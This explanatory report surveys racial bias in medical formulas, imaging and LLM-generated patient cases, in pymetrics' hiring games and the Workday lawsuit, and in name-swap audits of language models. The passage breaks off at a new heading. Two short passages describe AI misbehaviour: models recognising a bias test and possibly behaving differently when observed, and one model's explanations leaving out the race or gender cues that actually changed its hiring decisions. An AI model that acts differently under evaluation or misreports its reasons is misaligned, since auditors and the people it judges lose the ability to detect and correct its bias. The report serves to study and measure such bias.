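A March 2026 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* measured the results among 181,314 transplant candidates, 56,344 of them Black, according to BlackDoctor's *Correcting Race-Based Kidney Equations Led to More Kidney Transplants for Black Candidates*. By June 2025, programmes had restored 51,061 years of waiting time to 21,119 people, with a median of 1.7 years each. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy Associated With Increased Kidney Transplants for Black Patients* reports that the policy was associated with 5.3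 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The researchers compared transplant rates before and after the policy began, so another change at about the same time could account for part of the increase.

The correction reached only some of the people who might have needed it. Jesse Schold, a researcher at the University of Colorado, found that programmes adjusted 32% of Black candidates' listings in the first year, according to CU Anschutz. To claim lost waiting time for a patient, a programme needs evidence that the patient would have qualified earlier, usually an old blood test. People who had little medical care before their kidneys failed may not have one. The policy also does nothing for patients who have not been referred to a transplant programme. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports that transplant rates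 have begun to fall again, and that experts point to barriers to getting on the waiting list.

### Does removing race always help?

More and more medical institutions and specialties are giving up tools that use race, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). But in The Markup's *Is the Patient Black?* (2025), Durham counted 42 risk calculators that still used race or ethnicity in March 2025, along with 15 medications, five medical devices, five laboratory results and one recommendation for therapy. McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) notes that health systems have adopted even the new kidney equation unevenly. The California Health Care Foundation says progress has been slow partly because clinicians, software vendors, specialist societies and insurers each control part of the process.

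Removing race from a medical equation can replace one error with another. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed the 2021 kidney equation, compared it with direct measurements of kidney function. The old equation had overestimated Black patients' function by a median of 3.7 points and other patients' by 0.5. The new one underestimated Black patients' function by 3.6 points and overestimated other patients' by 3.9. For a Black patient who needs a transplant, the new error is much less harmful than the old one. But a low estimate can lead a doctor to withhold a drug that the kidneys clear, or to reject a willing kidney donor. Inker and colleagues got more accurate results without using race by adding a second blood marker, cystatin C.

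Race adjustment could also hide disease in lung tests. Doctors compare a patient's breathing with the expected value for a healthy person, and older formulas set a lower expected value for Black patients, so damaged lungs could look normal. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* (2021) reports that doctors find more lung disease, and more severe disease, among Black patients when they drop the adjustment.

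Removing race from a model of colorectal cancer risk, by contrast, made its predictions worse for Black people. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024), which Obermeyer co-wrote, examined a model that uses family history. Black participants' records were less likely to mention relatives who had had cancer. Without race, the model treated a blank entry the same way for everyone, and so underestimated Black participants' risk. Black participants made up 74.4% of the half ranked at highest risk when the model included race, but 66.1% when it did not. If doctors used the model to decide whom to screen, removing race would direct some screening away from Black people who needed it.

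The two sides of this debate therefore agree more than they may seem to. The kidney equation's critics objected to an adjustment that delayed treatment, while the cancer study supports one that makes up for incomplete records. Better records would be preferable to either adjustment, because a racial adjustment applies the group's average gap to everyone in it, including Black patients whose family history is complete. Until hospitals have such records, they need to check each formula against patients' actual health and consider the consequences of a wrong result.

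### Models that can read race from X-rays

Removing race from a formula is technically simple, but removing it from medical images may not be possible. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained models to predict patients' recorded race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists cannot do. Given X-rays of two patients, one from a racial group and one from outside it, the models could tell which was which between 91% and 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

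The researchers looked for an obvious clue but found none. Body mass index alone gave a result of only 55%, and the diseases in the images gave 61%. The models still worked when the researchers filtered the images so heavily that a person could hardly recognize them as X-rays.

The models predicted how hospitals had recorded people's race, and any physical or technical feature that differs on average between those groups could help them do it. Their success therefore does not mean that race is a biological essence. In a 2024 study of chest X-rays, William Lotter found that some of the information about race comes from how hospitals take and process the images. If one hospital has mostly Black patients and uses particular settings on its machines, those settings can act as a proxy for race.

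A diagnostic model does not necessarily use race, but it could learn to if race helped it match its training labels, for example because doctors had missed a disease more often in Black patients. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues (2024) found that imaging models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps in accuracy between groups. Methods that closed the gaps at one hospital often failed at another. Deleting race from patients' records therefore does not guarantee that a hospital's software ignores race.

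### Language models and invented patients

Large language models can also associate a disease with a race even when nobody asks about race. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2025) had GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each invent 100 patient cases for each of ten diseases. They told the models to follow real US racial distributions and avoid stereotypes, but every model departed significantly from those distributions for every disease. GPT-4.1 came closest overall, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was furthest away.

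The models wrote the cases one at a time, which made the test harder. If 40% of people with a disease are Black and a model always describes a typical patient, all 100 of its cases may be Black. This seems to have happened with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. The published statistics imply that all five models produced the same racial split, which would be very unlikely unless each one had given all 100 patients the same race. Travis Zack and colleagues, whose method Xing and Gouliev adapted, had earlier found that GPT-4 made nearly all its invented sarcoidosis patients Black.

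Such cases can do harm if teachers use them to train medical students or developers use them to train other software. A student who has seen sarcoidosis only in Black patients may be slow to recognize it in an Asian patient, and a harm of representation would then affect who gets treatment.

The second experiment was a matched-pair audit extended to four groups. Xing and Gouliev took ten real emergency cases, described each patient as Black, white, Hispanic or Asian, and asked each model for a ranked list of ten possible diagnoses. They ran each version ten times and recorded where the experts' top three diagnoses appeared in the list. They found no statistically significant racial differences for GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek V3, but found two for Gemini 2.5 Pro, four for Llama 3.3 and eight for Grok 3.

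The smaller counts may be due to chance. If the study made one comparison for each racial group in each case, there were 40 comparisons, and about two would pass the usual 5% test even if race had no effect on the model's answers. Chance is a less likely explanation for Grok 3's count of eight. Ten repetitions of each version may also have been too few to detect small differences. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the ranking of these five is weak evidence about the ones doctors might use now.

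GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 each did well in one experiment and badly in the other because the two experiments have different standards. In the first, a model should reproduce real racial differences in disease, while in the second, the patient's race should not change the diagnosis. Both standards are defensible, but a hospital that tested only diagnoses would not notice that the same model generates stereotyped patients.

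Xing and Gouliev also tried to reduce the differences in diagnosis by connecting DeepSeek V3 to web search and a library of real cases with expert answers. Most of their measures improved slightly, but DeepSeek V3 had shown no significant differences before this change. If the library included the ten test cases, the system could have looked up the experts' answers, which it could not do for a new patient.

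## Hiring algorithms: the pymetrics data and the Workday lawsuit

An employer that screens out an applicant rarely learns whether it was right. Outsiders know even less, since the companies that sell screening software seldom release their data. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) had unusual access to the records of one vendor, pymetrics. The vendor's recommendations met the usual US standard across all jobs combined, but fell short of it for Black or Asian applicants in many individual jobs.

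### From online games to a recommendation

People who apply to a pymetrics client play 12 or 16 short online games that pymetrics designed to measure traits such as planning ability, altruism and processing speed. To measure how willing a player is to take risks, one game uses balloons that can pop. pymetrics stores the results and reuses them if the person applies for another job through its platform within 330 days.

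For each job, at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role play the same games. pymetrics then trains a model to distinguish their results from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. Across the data, 41.8% of applications fell below that threshold. Some employers divide the scores into finer bands, but Bommasani and colleagues count every score below 0.5 as a rejection. Each position received about 2,400 applications on average, too many for recruiters to read.

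A high score means that someone plays the games like the employer's chosen staff, which is not the same as being good at the job. If those staff are mostly white, the model may give higher scores for habits more common among white people. In an interview in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (Smith, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, suggested that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. For example, someone who has lived in poverty may respond to the risk of popping a balloon differently from someone who has always had enough to eat. She called this a guess, and the study has no evidence about causes.

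pymetrics tried to prevent such bias. Its models do not use an applicant's name, race or gender, and the company adjusts them during training. A study that pymetrics funded inspected seven models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact, the US legal term for a substantially lower selection rate for one group. But a model can meet such a constraint on the people in its training data and fail it on the people who later apply, if they play differently. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models, so they could not check whether this happened.

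The data cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The jobs ranged from moving goods in warehouses to financial analysis. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential business information but could not block the findings.

### The four-fifths rule

US agencies have used the four-fifths rule since 1978 to decide which hiring practices deserve a closer look. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact:

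impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group.

With few applicants, a ratio below 0.8 can easily arise by chance. Bommasani and colleagues therefore also required the difference to be statistically significant, which they tested with

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)].

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the most selected group and s₂ that of the other group, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant. If an employer selects 26 of 40 white applicants (65%) and 20 of 40 Black applicants (50%), the impact ratio is 0.77, but z is 1.4, so the difference could be due to chance. With 400 applicants in each group and the same rates, z is 4.3 and the job shows adverse impact.

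Across all positions, the pymetrics models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The difference is certainly not due to chance, since with roughly 155,000 applications from Black people and 640,000 from white people, z is about 41. The vendor passes only because a gap of this size counts as too small to matter under the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published a similar result.

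### The same data, position by position

US guidelines call for assessing adverse impact separately for each job, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the test for every position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. Because so many tests could flag some positions by chance, they applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5% or less.

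| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation rate, all positions together | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio, all positions together | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
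| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

If the models had recommended Black applicants for the flagged positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications would have gone forward. That implies an average gap of about 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 out of 115,317 applications, or about 25 points.

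Accounts of the study often confuse the share of Black applicants' applications that went to such positions (26%) with the share of Black applicants who applied to them (about 31%). Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), which the researchers wrote themselves, gives 26% as the share of applicants. The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions that the researchers could test, not of all 1,746. Without the correction for multiple tests, the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants rises from 82 to 136. The uncorrected number may matter to a regulator, who could test only a single employer's jobs.

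Gender gaps were much rarer. Only 17 positions (1.8%) showed adverse impact on women and one on men, so an audit by gender alone would have found few problems. When the researchers divided applicants by both race and gender, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on their group. These shares are higher than the 25.9% for all Black applicants partly because dividing applicants into more and smaller groups tends to raise the highest selection rate at a position, which is the rate every other group is compared with.

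### How pooling hides a gap

Stanford HAI's article gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The numbers in the table are invented and do not come from the article.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 |
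| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs together | 110 of 200 (55%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 1.00 |

The warehouse job fails the four-fifths rule for white applicants and the finance job fails it for Black applicants, yet the two groups' combined selection rates are equal. The warehouse job's higher selection rate for Black applicants does not help a Black person applying for the finance job.

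Bana told Smith that the pymetrics data roughly followed this pattern, but the published figures suggest that pooling mainly diluted the problem. Only four positions showed adverse impact on white applicants, so few jobs can have resembled the invented warehouse. About three quarters of Black applicants' applications went to positions that the test did not flag, and these raised the overall ratio to 0.90.

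The distinction matters in New York City, where Local Law 144 requires an annual independent bias audit of software that substantially assists or replaces hiring decisions. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge that data. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), an audit of pymetrics under this law, used combined data from 2022. It reported impact ratios of 0.915 for Black applicants and 0.917 for Asian applicants, and BABL AI gave the product an overall "PASS".

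A newer audit, which BABL AI completed in July 2025, covers applications from 2024. pymetrics presents the results in *Understanding Your Assessment*. Black applicants have the highest selection rate of the large groups, at 59.0%. The ratio is 0.97 for white applicants and 0.91 for Asian applicants. The overall gap between Black and white applicants has reversed since the study period. But the audit still pools jobs, so it cannot show whether the gaps in individual jobs have closed.

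pymetrics tells readers of that document that its assessments are fair and do not disproportionately disadvantage anyone by race or gender. Its owner, Harver, has not publicly answered the finding about individual positions. The company did not respond to a request for comment from Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

### Rejection by every employer that uses the same vendor

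When someone applies to two companies that use pymetrics, both use the same set of game results. Forty-two of the models screened applicants for more than one company, so anyone who applied to two companies that shared a model got the same score from both. Few people did this. Much more often, different models scored the applicant, but they still tended to agree with one another.

Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. To find out whether this was more than chance, Bommasani and colleagues calculated how often it would happen if the positions' decisions were independent, by multiplying their rejection rates. If all four positions had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the result would be 0.418⁴, or about 3%. If they also used the same model, 41.8% of applicants would be rejected by all four, because anyone rejected once would be rejected every time. The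 researchers used each position's own rejection rate, so their baseline is not exactly 3%, but total rejection was more common than the baseline for every number of applications they examined.

The most quoted figure from the pymetrics data is that 4% of people who applied to ten positions were rejected from all of them. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so the 4% is about 21 people. The result for four applications is much more reliable because it is based on 35,712 people.

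For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier field experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies. Total rejection in that experiment was about as common as chance predicted. Bommasani's team suggests that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore come from the companies' use of a single vendor. But Kline's team had made its invented applicants about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. A weak candidate might be rejected by ten companies that share no software. Bommasani's team had no separate measure of how good the applicants were, so it cannot tell how much of the excess the vendor caused.

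In a simulation, pymetrics ran 495 of its models on the stored results of 939 applicants. Each applicant would have been recommended by at least 52 models, so nobody in the sample was unsuited to every job by pymetrics' own standard. Applying to more jobs would therefore help, but an applicant would need to apply to about 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if employers decided independently.

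The researchers did not report total rejection by race, so these results do not show that it happened more often to Black or Asian applicants. The connection with racial bias is indirect. When each employer designs its own screening, a candidate rejected because of one employer's bias may do better with the next, but a fault in a vendor's games or training method can hurt the candidate's chances with all of the vendor's clients.

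### What the pymetrics results can support

About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so Bommasani and colleagues could not test many positions or count every affected applicant. They expect their counts to be too low as a result, which is likely true of the totals. The percentages could be too high or too low if people who withhold their race play the games differently or apply for different jobs.

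Many of the jobs may also lie outside US law. Only about 35% of the applicants who gave a country named the United States, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule is still a useful benchmark for those jobs, but no US agency could enforce it. The data end in 2022, and Harver may have changed its models since.

Even for American jobs, adverse impact is only the first step towards proving unlawful discrimination. The employer can answer that the test is related to the job and serves a real business need. Applicants can then try to show that another method would meet the same need with less disparity. The study leaves both questions open because it did not test whether the games predict job performance and had no information on alternative models. It also does not show whom the employers eventually hired, and the federal guidelines generally direct agencies to examine the whole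 hiring process before any single stage.

Employers could gather some of the missing evidence themselves. Bana advises them to let a random sample of applicants past the screening stage, regardless of score, and track how they perform. If low scorers perform as well as high scorers, the employer has little reason to keep a test that rejects more Black applicants.

The federal standard may soon change. Under the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), aptitude tests and similar requirements would also count as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary, according to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, Courthouse News, 2026). An employer could then defend the pymetrics games with much less evidence.

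Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review. The National Law Review reported that the agency planned to act in November 2026, effective January 2027, but had not yet issued a final rule. Withdrawal would remove the EEOC's rule of thumb, but applicants could still sue under the Civil Rights Act.

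### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, brought the best-known lawsuit of this kind in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, a large human resources vendor, and that all of them rejected him. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections came within hours, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that no person had read the applications. Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that the software could have used this as a proxy for his race.

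The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, and that the AI reproduces past bias as a result. Workday denies this and says its tools assess qualifications. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a CV with those in the job advertisement and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Another, Spotlight, measures how well an application fits a job, and a third, Fetch, finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider.

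Workday's main defence has been that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, the federal court in San Francisco ruled that the case could go ahead on the theory that Workday acts as its customers' agent, which would make it directly liable. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) describes how the court distinguished Workday's tools from a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40, the company that sells the spreadsheet has no part in the decision. Workday's tools, as the plaintiffs describe them, do a recruiter's traditional work by rejecting some candidates and recommending others.

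That line would be hard to apply to a product like pymetrics, where the employer picks which staff applicants should resemble and the vendor builds the model. The court in the Workday case has deferred a similar question, whether any disparity comes from Workday's algorithms or from employers' preferences.

The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. The group is limited to applicants whom Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened. The plaintiffs added a sex discrimination claim in 2026. In June 2026, the judge let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out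 Of AI Bias Suit*.

The plaintiffs have had less success in getting evidence. In May 2026, the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, and in July it confirmed that Workday does not possess the data in the legal sense, even though the data are stored on its servers. Customers keep the data in separate accounts that Workday may not freely open. The court also let Workday withhold its own bias tests of Candidate Skills Match, because its lawyers had used the tests to give legal advice. Bommasani and colleagues could measure racial gaps only because pymetrics voluntarily supplied each applicant's score and, where known, race.

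In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, including Black applicants. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the group suing over age discrimination. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcome, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

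That comparison proves little about bias. BIN 1230 cites the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications through Workday's system in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, most applicants will be rejected or hear nothing from almost every employer, whether or not it uses AI. A better test would compare the selection rates of Black and white applicants for the same kinds of job at both sets of employers.

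No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Judge Rita Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. She will decide whether applicants can sue together, but not whether the software discriminated against them.

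## Language models that judge people by name

The plaintiffs in the Workday case have struggled to obtain records of how the software treated applicants. Researchers can create such records themselves for a general-purpose language model by sending it the same application under different names. Some of these audits found that models prefer white applicants, while others found that they prefer Black applicants. Researchers found no reliable preference in several recent models.

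### From human employers to language models

In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Some had names typical of white Americans, such as Emily, and others had names typical of Black Americans, such as Lakisha. Résumés with white names drew 50% more replies, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). Patrick Kline's later experiment with 108 large companies found a gap of 1.6 points among applicants to the same employer.

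Gao and colleagues put language models in the employer's place. The table shows a pair of prompts similar to theirs, with invented details.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | You are a hiring manager. Should this applicant get a phone interview? Answer yes or no. | The same |
| Job | Office assistant, Chicago | The same |
| Name | Emily Walsh | Lakisha Washington |
| Education | Business degree, state university | The same |
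| Experience | Two years as a receptionist | The same |

The model receives each prompt separately, so it cannot compare the two applicants. If it answers "yes" to prompt A and "no" to prompt B, the name probably made the difference. But one pair is weak evidence of racial bias, because the model might favor the Black applicant in the next pair.

Gao and colleagues tested each model on 24,024 pairs of applicants, one with a white name and one with a Black name, based on about 6,000 real job postings. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in all but 1,396 pairs. In 953 of these it accepted only the applicant with the white name, and in 443 only the applicant with the Black name. Its acceptance rate was therefore 2.1 percentage points higher for applicants with white names ((953 − 443) ÷ 24,024).

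### Results that point in opposite directions

The strongest evidence of a preference for white names comes from models used to compare texts rather than write answers. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that convert a text into a list of numbers, so that a program can measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. They added names to 554 résumés from nine occupations and checked whose résumés ranked among the closest matches. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests, and women's names in 11.1%. Black men's names never had an advantage over white men's, according to the University of Washington (2024).

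The 85.1% figure is the share of tests with a statistically significant gap, so it does not show how large the gaps were. The result also depends on the choice of names. Typical white names tend to appear more often in the text that models learn from, so a model might favour them because they are familiar. When Wilson and Caliskan changed how they matched the names for frequency, the group with the advantage in most tests could switch from white to Black.

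Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found modest differences in the opposite direction. They obtained 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of video interviews, and made eight versions of each by changing the name, pronouns and other signs of race and gender. Eight chat models then rated the applicants from 1 to 5. The models generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants slightly higher than white applicants, and women higher than men.

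In *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), Jiafu An and colleagues report that the effect of race depended on gender. Five models scored about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, a Black man's chance of an interview would fall by 1.4 percentage points and a Black woman's would rise by 1.7. With equal numbers in each group, the average gap between Black and white applicants would be about 0.07 points, so an audit by race alone could easily miss the penalty for Black men.

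*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports that models that were almost neutral in a simple hiring test became biased when the prompt also described a real company. Mistral Small went from a 2-point gap to an 11-point gap in interview rates in favour of Black applicants. Across models and settings, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, even though all the prompts told the models not to discriminate.

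### Why the audits disagree

The findings disagree partly because the models differ. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models the same task, and only GPT-3.5 favoured white names. Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and four showed no clear preference. Two of the nine results are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

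GPT-3.5 behaved differently in different audits. In one, it favoured minority applicants and women when rating teachers. In another, it favoured white applicants and men when answering yes or no about entry-level jobs. In a third, it favoured Black women and penalized Black men when scoring invented résumés. The three teams gave it different applications and asked for different kinds of answer, and they may also have used different versions of the model. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) also reports that the size and direction of the gaps between groups varied with the model and the type of résumé.

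Results also depend on what the model is asked to decide. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, most of them older, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions. All five gave men higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%. One of them, GPT-3.5, had scored women's résumés higher in An's experiment. Racial differences were less consistent between models. The versions also listed different memberships and, for some groups, a language, so the racial comparisons don't isolate the effect of the name.

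Rewording the instructions seems to matter less than adding information. Gaebler and colleagues found the same general pattern with several versions of their prompt, even when they moved the school district to a mostly white part of West Virginia. In Karvonen and Marks' experiments, adding a description of Meta to the prompt produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in three leading models. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason step by step, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Removing the company's statements about diversity made little difference, so those statements do not explain the gaps.

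Safety training is a plausible explanation for the preferences for minority applicants. After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers train it further to follow instructions and avoid discriminatory answers. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the teacher study, suggests that this training overcorrected. The text-matching results fit this explanation, because the models that favoured white names were built from a model that had learned only to predict text.

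None of these studies tested the explanation by comparing the same model before and after safety training. The simpler explanation, that companies fixed an old bias against Black people and then overcorrected, also fits the evidence poorly. The only 2023 model in Gao's audit was GPT-3.5, and Gaebler's team found preferences for minority applicants in models from the same period.

### Audits of models from 2026

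In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The models judged job applications, loan files and emergency patients from AgentFairBench, the test by Morla and colleagues. Each model rated the profiles one at a time, gave a yes-or-no decision on each, and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white and other names remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

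Models rated job applications with Black names 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction. The data rule out a ranking penalty in hiring as large as the one an earlier study found in charity decisions. For loans and medical triage, the ranking tests were too imprecise to rule out a penalty that large.

Qwen3.5, a Chinese model, was tested in both this audit and Gao's, and in Gao's it favoured Black names by about one percentage point. The results do not necessarily conflict, because detecting an effect that small in one model takes thousands of pairs, and Vohra and Ravikiran had only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision.

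A model might also behave better because it recognizes a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the same application under four names and later asked what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They always ranked the four candidates equally, but they did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. When the researchers disguised the test by using applications of different quality, the models identified it in only 2% of their answers, and no significant racial gap appeared.

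The order in which candidates were listed also affected their ranking. Those listed first gained 0.11 places, which was more than any racial or gender difference linked to names in the same test, although the data are not sufficient to establish that the order effect is truly larger.

In a follow-up with reworded instructions, applications with Black names scored 0.32 points lower. The researchers nearly reported this as bias before noticing that they had paired those names with weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01.

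### When a model favours minority applicants

A preference for Black applicants is still racial bias, and an employer who acted on it would be treating white applicants differently because of race. US employment law protects white applicants too. Such a preference also doesn't reliably make up for discrimination elsewhere. A Black applicant who benefits from one employer's language model may not be the one whom pymetrics' games screened out. In An's experiment, the models that favoured women mostly penalized Black men.

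An employer may also find the preference hard to notice. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which changing the applicant's apparent race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. The model's written explanations never mentioned race or gender and discussed only skills and experience.

Since instructions not to discriminate had failed, Karvonen and Marks changed the models' internal calculations. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared the average lists for texts about Black and white people, which gave them a direction, u, along which the two groups differ. They then replaced each list v with

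v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here v·u measures how far the list lies towards one group or the other, and b is the midpoint between the groups' averages. The formula moves every applicant to the midpoint and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender.

The method usually reduced the gaps to less than one percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when a résumé had no name but mentioned a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, so an employer that rents a closed model from a vendor cannot apply it.

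### Stated race and implied race in pain treatment

Safety training might teach a model to be careful when a prompt mentions race, but not when a name suggests it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) compared the two kinds of prompt. Patients from racial and ethnic minorities in the United States receive less pain treatment than white patients, and models could have learned this pattern from medical texts. One version of a case described "a 38-year-old Black woman", while the other gave only a name and an age, such as Lakisha Washington, 38.

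Young and Matthews began with four small models and six cases, then extended the audit to 17 models, some with several settings, and added 50 cases written by a clinician. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give opioids, which are strong painkillers. The larger audit produced 58,080 responses and 1,386 comparisons with white men. None of the differences remained statistically significant after correction for all the comparisons in the study.

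Six differences remained statistically significant after a less strict correction within a single model and setting. All six favoured Black patients and appeared when the prompt stated the patient's race. The differences in pain ratings were less than 0.2 points. The largest practical difference was that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, offered opioids to Black men and women about 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

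The audit gives little sign that names reveal a bias that stated race conceals, and it does not show that models respond very differently to the two cues. With reasoning off, DeepSeek rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher when their race was stated and 0.14 points higher when a name implied it, but only the stated-race result passed the test. Across the models and settings, the typical gap between Black and white patients was 0.03 points with stated race and 0.02 with names.

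The evidence on pain ratings is stronger than the evidence on opioids. In the 50 clinical cases, the data rule out average differences in pain ratings of more than about a quarter of a point. Data from the first six cases could not rule out gaps of 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. In the clinical cases, about half of the models and settings offered opioids to at least 95% of white men, so no other group could receive them much more often. Young and Matthews also wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first results, so the study is exploratory.

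The choice of model had a much larger effect than the patient's race. For the same white male patients, one small model chose the high opioid dose in 6% of its responses and another in 93%.

### How a weak result can look like a strong one

*From Minds to Models* (Guidetti and Ryan, 2026) shows how easily an audit can overstate racial differences. The researchers gave three older GPT models 14 prompts, such as a request to describe a brave leader, in versions that named one of eight racial categories or none. A program scored how positive each of the 378 answers was. The standard test found a statistically significant difference between the categories (p = 0.042), but a test that used the ranks of the scores did not (p = 0.145).

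Answers about Europeans were more positive than answers about Indigenous Australians, with p = 0.005 for that comparison alone. But there were 36 possible pairs of categories, and the researchers chose this one after looking at the data. Dividing the usual threshold of 0.05 by 36 gives 0.0014, which the result does not meet. Guidetti and Ryan call the evidence weak and treat the comparison only as an idea for further research. They add that an answer can score as negative because it describes a history of violence against a group, even if it expresses no negative attitude towards the group.

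### What does a name swap measure?

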